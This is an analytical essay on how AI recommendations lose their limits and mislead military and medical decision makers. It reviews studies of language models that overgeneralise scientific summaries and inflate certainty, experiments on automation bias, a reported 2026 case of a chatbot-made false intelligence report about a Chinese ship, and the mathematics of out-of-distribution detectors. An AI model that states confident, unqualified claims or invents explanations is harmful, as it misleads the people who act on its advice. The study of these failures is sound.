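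How people understand the output also matters. Language models can give false information confidently and invent reasons for their recommendations, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made users more likely to accept wrong advice. This adds to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that shows where a number comes from. "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future, but if the commander is told that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three warning signs, he or she can ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar.

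The breadth of language models is also useful. An officer can tell one in a sentence that low cloud blocks the laser, while the simple planning aid would need new code. The best DASH-3 tools could take in a long, unfamiliar briefing. Probasco and colleagues don't object to language models, but want developers to test each one for a defined set of tasks.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that these tests must reproduce the conditions in which forces use the systems. Developers' own tests may not do so. Anthropic gave its models intelligence-analysis tasks that typically included about 37,000 words of material. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes, while a person would need about 2.5 hours just to read the material. Anthropic regards the results as a guide to differences between models, not as an absolute measure of performance in realistic settings.

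Tests also lose value when the model changes. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has used Anthropic's Claude for its language-model functions. It also reports that in 2026, after a dispute over terms of use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software works with many models. A replacement may fit into the same screens and menus but fail on different problems, so staff who have learned where Claude's advice is unreliable will have to learn this again for the new model.

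## How over-generalised recommendations mislead decision makers

The planning aid in the earlier example gave the drone a 90% chance of destroying a missile launcher, even under low cloud. An officer might have caught the error if the recommendation had arrived with the conditions of the trials attached. Those conditions tend to drop out as people and software pass a result along. Suppose the 90% came from 40 trials:

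| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | In 40 summer trials over open desert, under a clear sky, the drone's missile destroyed 36 launchers | Nothing |
| Planning aid | Drone: 90% chance of success | Season, terrain, weather and number of trials |
| Staff summary | The drone destroys missile launchers | The one failure in ten |
| Commander's briefing | Use the drone against missile launchers | Any sign that the advice rests on trials |

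The briefing covers every season and every kind of weather, but the evidence comes from only one season and one kind of weather. This can happen without anyone in this chain lying or miscalculating.

The simple aid leaves out the conditions because its developers gave it no way to state them. A language model could include them but often doesn't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models favour helpful, decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty and rarely use words such as "possibly". It also cites Harsha and colleagues (2023), who asked models to rate their confidence in their own explanations. The ratings averaged 94%, whether the explanations were good or bad.

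People also quote test scores without the conditions under which they were measured. A hospital might quote Epic's own AUC for the first sepsis model as if it applied to the hospital's patients. Someone preparing a slide might include "97% valid" but leave out the conditions of the DASH-3 experiment because they take longer to explain.

### How language models broaden findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models leave out the limits of scientific findings. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers then marked each original and each summary for generalised conclusions, meaning those that described a whole category instead of the people studied, put a past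 result into the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. The last two rows of the drone table would count as generalised under this definition.

One study found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison, and added a claim of safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

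Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows the share for some of the models' summaries, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
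| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions, and across the models it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they did not test that explanation. A more mundane possibility is that the instruction did not mention scope, and a model can leave out the dose of a drug without introducing anything that looks like an inaccuracy.

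They also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where clinical experts write short summaries of medical articles. The experts' summaries generalised about as much as the articles themselves. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would have one. Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done worse than they did.

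Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models because the models' summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they generalised. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate of the originals, and a sample of 100 may have been too small to establish the difference. The comparison with human summaries did not include any Claude models.

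Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that much of what Peters and Chin-Yee count as overgeneralisation is routine in the discussion sections of research articles, where authors are supposed to go beyond their results. This is a fair point about the percentages, which include changes from "did not increase" to "does not increase" even though the evidence sometimes justifies them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether it did, so they measured how often models broaden a claim, not how often the broader claim is false. But someone who asks for a summary of a trial hasn't asked for the broader claim, and can't tell from the summary that the model added it.

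### Later tests, and how people read the result

Later studies found similar problems, although none repeats the original test exactly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined certainty instead of scope. When models rewrote scientific and medical text, they changed how certain it sounded in up to 75% of outputs, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested clinical notes, where a possible tumour and a definite one call for different treatment. When summarising, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b turned uncertain findings into definite ones at rates of 38% to 42%. Prompts designed to guard against this cut the rates to between 24% and 29%, so prompting that targets the problem can reduce it, but much of it remains.

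The studies disagree about another remedy, lowering the "temperature" setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero. *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that greedy decoding, a nearly identical setting in which the model always picks the most likely word, consistently increased the distortion. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a developer would have to test the setting on their own task.

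Readers can widen a claim further. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees read one-sentence findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" and rated how widely each applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For unqualified sentences, laypeople's ratings were about 0.3 points broader than psychologists' and about 0.5 points broader than biomedical researchers'. Experts from outside the sciences read the sentences about as broadly as laypeople did, but that group was small.

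ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings than any of the laypeople's averages, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. When Peters and colleagues asked for the best way to report a typical finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare claim, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. A specialist may therefore write a short sentence and mean it narrowly, a model may repeat it without the surrounding caveats, and a commander may take it to apply everywhere. The rating differences are modest, though, and nobody in the study had to act on what they read.

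### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

A document's format can give a claim authority without adding evidence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

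Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays the steps CNN's sources described. An analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

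According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the result looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had produced its contents and got the cargo wrong, and they called off the operation.

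The second use of AI changed only the presentation. A chatbot's answer on a screen prompts readers to ask whether it is right, but the same answer in a formal intelligence report does not, because they expect such a report to rest on an analyst's judgement of the evidence.

CNN's four sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the command has commented. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is not known which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. The case therefore does not show that distribution shift caused the error. Chatbots also make mistakes on material similar to their training data, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of mistake this was without knowing which chatbot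 was used and what text it read.

The officials could correct the report because they still had access to the material behind it. Spitale and Germani (2026) make a related proposal in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*. They argue that tools that summarise scientific literature should report both how much a summary removes and whether the reader can recover the missing context, and that the second matters more.

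### When following advice starts to do harm

Advice without its limits does damage only if someone follows it outside them. Suppose an officer working alone picks the best option 70% of the time. With the planning aid, the officer takes its recommendation in 90% of cases and relies on his or her own judgement in the other 10%. If the aid is right 90% of the time in clear weather, the pair is right in

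0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88% of cases.

Under low cloud the aid is right only 40% of the time, while the officer's own judgement is as good as before. If the officer keeps following the aid in 90% of cases, the pair is right in

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43% of cases.

The officer would have done far better with no aid at all. A more sceptical officer, who follows the aid in only 30% of cases, loses less under cloud but also gains less in clear weather:

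| | Aid alone | Officer alone | Officer follows 90% of advice | Officer follows 30% of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Low cloud | 40% | 70% | 43% | 61% |

The benefit of the advice equals the share of advice the officer follows, multiplied by the difference between the aid's accuracy and the officer's. An officer who follows 90% of the advice gains 18 points of accuracy in clear weather and loses 27 under cloud, so the losses outweigh the gains if more than 40% of days are cloudy. The threshold is the same for the sceptical officer, because following less advice shrinks gains and losses in proportion. Either officer would do better by following the aid in clear weather and ignoring it under cloud, but this requires knowing that cloud affects the aid's accuracy.

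The calculation assumes that, in each kind of weather, the officer is equally likely to follow the advice whether the advice is right or wrong, and whether his or her own answer is right or wrong. Real officers may do better, because some bad advice looks bad. Suppose the officer follows 95% of the right advice and only 50% of the wrong advice. The pair is then right about 60% of the time under cloud, which is still worse than the officer alone. To get back to 70%, the officer would have to reject nearly three-quarters of the aid's wrong answers. The result could also be worse than 43%, for example if the officer tends to be wrong on the same cases as the aid.

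### Experiments on reliance

Few experiments directly compare people's reliance on AI in familiar and unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) made this comparison in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They argued that tests of human–AI teams should include cases on which the AI performs worse, and ran large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. Results differed clearly between the two types of example, so a team's score on familiar cases poorly predicts its performance on unfamiliar ones.

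Most other experiments supply wrong advice on purpose, which imitates what an AI might do in new conditions. The best-known of these is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was as follows:

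| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The design resembles deploying an AI system that performs well at its first few sites and then poorly at a later one. But the falls of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm, because they compare the radiologists' performance with wrong advice to their performance with right advice. Part of each fall is the loss of the AI's help, which the radiologists would not have had if they had worked without it.

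A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The very experienced readers appeared unaffected, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this result needs a larger test, particularly since the mammography experts were affected.

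The effect also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment.

The closest military evidence comes from an aircraft-recognition task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), for which Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a suggestion, which might be wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

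Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice and civilians in 9.0%, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When they looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

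The comparison is encouraging, but the two groups differed in more than military training. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The civilians also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about as many as they would have by guessing, while the cadets got 77%. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to accept a suggestion, but the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. Cadets are also not serving officers, and a cadet identifying aircraft on a screen is under much less pressure than a staff officer with a boarding team waiting.

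### Rejecting good advice

People also make avoidable mistakes when they refuse sound advice. Researchers call this refusal algorithm aversion when the advice comes from an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own judgement.

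Their experiment appears to show that aversion is the more common error. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably far too high, because the published table seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer in such a round would count as having rejected correct advice. The table covers 516 rounds, which is nearly all of the roughly 519 in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with advice in 44% of rounds).

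A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gives clearer evidence. Half worked through written cases with conventional resources, and the rest could also use a language model. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. By the formula in the drone example, we would expect physicians who followed the model about one time in eight to gain 2 of those 16 points. But the physicians in the trial may not have knowingly rejected its advice. Some may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did.

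*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial, in which physicians received information in stages, found a modest improvement. The models in these trials are also much less capable than current ones. As a model becomes more accurate, people who ignore it miss more correct advice, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious can do net harm in the conditions the system handles well.

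### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they have a disappointing record. In experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, people who could explore the AI's reasons interactively found its assistance more useful, but their performance improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's answer, then its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempts often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The results are far too uncertain statistically to show how large the effect is, but they agree with the research on invented explanations that Probasco and colleagues cite.

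Displayed confidence is little help if it stays high in new conditions, as the planning aid's 90% does under cloud. A label describing the system's testing has a similar weakness. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" and told others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time with the first label and 4.6% with the second, while the rates for matched civilians were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). So people with some training can respond to a statement about test conditions, although in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either label. If an army copied a label from desert trials onto a system used in snow, cadets who paid attention to labels would trust the system too much.

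A general warning that an AI system is unreliable doesn't help readers tell which advice is wrong, and it doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

The evidence on training is mixed. Experience partly protected radiologists, and the cadets, who study AI as part of their degree, did better than civilians. But people were not randomly assigned to become cadets or experts, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of instruction. Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be the most overconfident. If that holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could increase over-reliance before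 further study reduced it.

Another proposal is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which at least gives them something to compare the advice with. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, and even civilians followed wrong advice much less often than the radiologists seem to have, but the comparison can't show that committing first caused the difference, because the tasks were completely different and no group in the aircraft experiments saw the advice first. The physicians in the blood-disease study also answered first, and biased advice still didn't help them. Under time pressure, an officer may not be able to work out a plan before reading the aid's.

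Being able to check the advice seems to matter more than having a reason to doubt it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. The planning aid could support this simply by printing "tested in clear sky only" next to the 90%. An officer could compare that with the weather in seconds, without understanding how the aid works. The label would not help with conditions that nobody thought to record, or with changes that an officer can't see.

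## Detecting an unfamiliar input

When a label stating the test conditions isn't enough, engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector. This software scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

Engineers choose a formula that gives each input x a score s(x), with higher scores for stranger inputs. They then score familiar inputs that the model did not train on, and set a threshold above most of those scores. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give 95% as a typical share. If the army sorts 1,000 held-out desert patches from lowest to highest score, the threshold goes just above the 950th score. Another share may suit the army better, depending on how harmful false alarms and misses are.

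This procedure needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and many scores work without retraining the model. It keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%, as long as new familiar inputs resemble the held-out ones. Engineers can't use it to predict how many unfamiliar inputs will score above the threshold, because that depends on the scoring formula and on which unfamiliar inputs arrive.

### Scores from the model's answers

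The simplest score uses the highest class probability:

s(x) = 1 − max p(k|x)

Here p(k|x) is the softmax probability of class k, and the maximum is over all classes. The score relies on the model being unsure about unfamiliar inputs. But the army's vehicle detector called the dark rock on snow a vehicle with 99.97% confidence, so the rock's score is 0.0003, lower than that of any desert patch in the example. Even so, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this score as still highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

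The energy score uses the raw class scores z₁ to z_K, before softmax turns them into shares:

s(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K)

The energy score relies on familiar inputs having at least one high raw score. The snow-covered boulder had raw scores of −10 and −14. A desert vehicle with raw scores of 4 and 0 has the same gap, so the vehicle detector gives both answers 98% confidence, but the boulder's energy is about 10 and the vehicle's is about −4. The higher energy marks the boulder as unfamiliar. Energy would miss the dark rock if its gap of 8 came from raw scores of 4 and −4. The rock's energy would be −4, while the desert patches in that example, with their gaps also split evenly around zero, would all have energies between −1.1 and −0.7. The rock would therefore look more familiar than the desert.

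Another score comes from training several copies of the model and measuring how much they disagree:

s(x) = H(average of the copies' probabilities) − average of H(each copy's probabilities)

H is entropy, which is zero when one class has a probability of 100% and largest when all classes are equally likely. If one copy gives "target" a 99% probability and another gives "not a target" 99%, their average is 50–50 and the score is 0.64. If both copies give 50–50 because the picture is ambiguous, the score is zero, since their predictions match. The method relies on the copies having learned different patterns. Five copies that all rely on tyre marks will make the same mistake on rocky ground, and the score will stay low. Running five copies also takes five times as much computing as running one.

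### Scores from distance to the training data

A network's inner layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and an unfamiliar image may have features unlike those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the image's features, μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the features vary, separately and together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula measures each feature's distance from the average in standard deviations, squares it, and adds the results. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another has a standard deviation of 0.5. An input two units from the average on only the first feature scores 1, while an input two units away on only the second scores 16.

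The formula assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud and that all the clouds have a similar shape. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that real features may not fit this description. If vehicles seen from the side and vehicles seen from above form two clouds, their average lies in the empty space between them, and a strange image that lands there gets a low score.

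The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem:

s(x) = distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training image's features

An image in the empty space has no close neighbours, so it scores high. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds, but it requires storing the training features, searching them for every new input and updating them when the data change. As a compromise, Yahiaoui and colleagues divide each class into clusters, record the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster, and count how many of a new input's features fall outside those ranges.

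Both distance scores depend on features that the network learned for a different purpose, and those features may not capture what separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. If they don't, a better distance measure won't help.

### Why likelihood can favour foreign images

A generative model seems to offer a more direct solution. It learns the distribution of the inputs without labels and assigns each input a probability density p(x). The score is s(x) = −ln p(x), which works only if unfamiliar inputs have a lower density than familiar ones.

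Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. They trained a generative model called Glow on one set of images and tested it on another. The table gives the average number of bits per colour or brightness value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood:

| Training images | New images from the same set | Foreign images |
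|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference in the first row comes to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles than to the house numbers.

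Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10 because their colour values have a similar average but vary less. Suppose a single colour value in the training data follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its log density is a constant minus x²/2, so values near 0 get the highest density. Values from another dataset with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 lie closer to 0, so their log density is 0.375 higher on average. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to about 1,150.

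An image's density is a poor guide to whether it resembles the training images. If a model treats an image as 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sum of their squares is nearly always close to 3,072. An image with every value at 0 has the highest density, but the model would practically never generate it. Consistent with this, Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of images by making them greyer, and images of a single colour scored best. A patch filled with fog or fresh snow is close to a single colour, so a generative model trained on desert images might give it a very high likelihood.

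Their mathematical explanation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but it also correctly predicted which datasets would score higher under a model trained on ImageNet. An obvious fix is to raise an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is low. Li and colleagues object that researchers can define "typical" in several ways, which can produce very different alarms, and that the choice of definition can be arbitrary.

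Li and colleagues also show why a better generative model may not be a better detector. Suppose familiar values average 0 and foreign ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar group as from the foreign one. A model whose average is deliberately set far below zero would detect foreign values better because it would rate only high values as strange. But choosing that model requires knowing where the foreign values lie.

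### Benchmark results for similar and dissimilar inputs

Researchers test these scores by treating one dataset as familiar and others, with different classes, as unfamiliar. The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), called AUC in the sepsis studies. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half.

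A second measure, FPR95, is calculated at a single threshold. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines it as the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the name for a different quantity in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags as unfamiliar when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Readers therefore need to check the definition before comparing figures from two papers.

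*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a new method for models that match images with text. Some of its results on OpenOOD datasets are:

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Similar: hand-picked objects (NINCO) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Dissimilar: surface textures | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar: CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 60.1% |
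| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar: handwritten digits | 99.97% | 0.01% |

The method almost perfectly separates photographs of objects from handwritten digits, but does much worse when both sets show everyday objects. Part of the difference on ImageNet arises because Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmark's unfamiliar datasets into harder and easier groups by how well detectors did on them. For CIFAR, they sorted the datasets by what the images show, so those results are better evidence that resemblance to the familiar images causes the difficulty.

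Li and colleagues demonstrated how this happens by training a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then testing it on dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles don't separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Similarly, the army's detector might flag a photograph of a ship but miss a new decoy, because the decoy has nearly all the features the network uses to recognise a vehicle.

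Detectors also vary a great deal in how well they work. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, an older method that combines Mahalanobis scores from several layers had an AUROC of only 46.7% on the similar images and 66.5% on the dissimilar ones. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was best on every dataset. Krumpl and colleagues report that methods that do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images.

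The network layer that is most useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs changes with the problem. When Krumpl and colleagues tuned a detector with examples of unfamiliar images, the tuning favoured early layers for one medical dataset, middle layers for another and late layers for ImageNet. An army that tuned its detector on images of snow might therefore make it worse at noticing images from a new camera. Krumpl and colleagues avoid such tuning by combining features from all depths and fitting the detector only to familiar data. They report the best average result across everyday, medical and industrial images, though an average doesn't guarantee good performance in any one new setting.

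### What an alarm is worth

AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose the army's system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and the out-of-distribution detector catches 60% of unfamiliar ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
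| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or about 11%, are correct, for the same reason that most alerts on the quiet border were false. Staff would have to check about nine inputs for each unfamiliar one they found, and 40 unfamiliar inputs would still go undetected.

Even with a better score that caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, the detector would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Raising the threshold to accept 99% of familiar inputs would cut the false alarms to 99, but the detector would also miss more unfamiliar inputs. If it caught only 30 of the 100, 23% of its alarms would be correct. When unfamiliar inputs arrive together, as they would after a move north, a rise in the number of alarms can reveal a problem even though no single alarm could establish it.

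### No detector works for every shift

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data alone.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect partly because some look the same as familiar ones. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones are indistinguishable blurred patches, and the rest are easy to tell apart. Let α be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector that accepts the blurred patches as familiar makes errors on 0.1α of all inputs, and one that flags them as unfamiliar makes errors on 0.1(1 − α). If α is 1%, accepting them gives an error rate of 0.1% and flagging them gives 9.9%. If α is 90%, accepting them gives 9% and flagging them gives 1%. The better rule therefore depends on α, which can't be estimated from the training data because they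 contain no unfamiliar inputs.

Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible even when no input could belong to both groups, because unfamiliar inputs may lie anywhere the training examples happen to leave empty. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so they hold even when no threshold has to be chosen.

These results rule out a universal detector, but more limited detectors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different situations.

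Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They prove that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar one, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

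That number could be enormous. Filling a region with ten features, each divided into ten intervals, could take ten billion examples. In practice, nobody knows the minimum distance either, and an enemy who builds convincing decoys is trying to reduce it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. If so, a detector that succeeds on a benchmark could still fail where those properties are missing.

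### Do the scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that neither class probabilities nor feature distances measure whether an input came from another distribution. Class probabilities measure whether a model is unsure which of its classes to choose, and feature distances measure whether an input produces unusual features. Both can therefore fail even when a person would find the difference obvious.

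A model may reasonably be uncertain about a familiar input, such as one of the many ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from outside ImageNet's classes, scores based on class probabilities had an AUROC of only about 60%. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, setting a threshold on scores of this type to accept 95% of familiar images meant also accepting, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as guessing.

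To test how well a network's features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of both. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even with the largest network they tested, trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, which may be too strong, because their classifier could draw only a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they had no way to identify which features mattered.

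The common remedies had problems of their own:

- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of foreign images improved detection on most tests. But it cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as noisy images.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked when the foreign examples in training resembled the later ones. A network that had learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
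- Disagreement among copies shrinks as the training data grow, because more data leave less doubt about the parameters. Unfamiliar inputs do not disappear at the same time.

A defender of these scores can reply that an indirect measurement may still be useful. A thermometer doesn't detect infections, but a doctor still learns something from a fever. Li and colleagues themselves find that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that training on more varied images generally helps. Their results show that the scores can't certify an input as familiar, but a score that flags an input as unfamiliar may still be one reason to check it.

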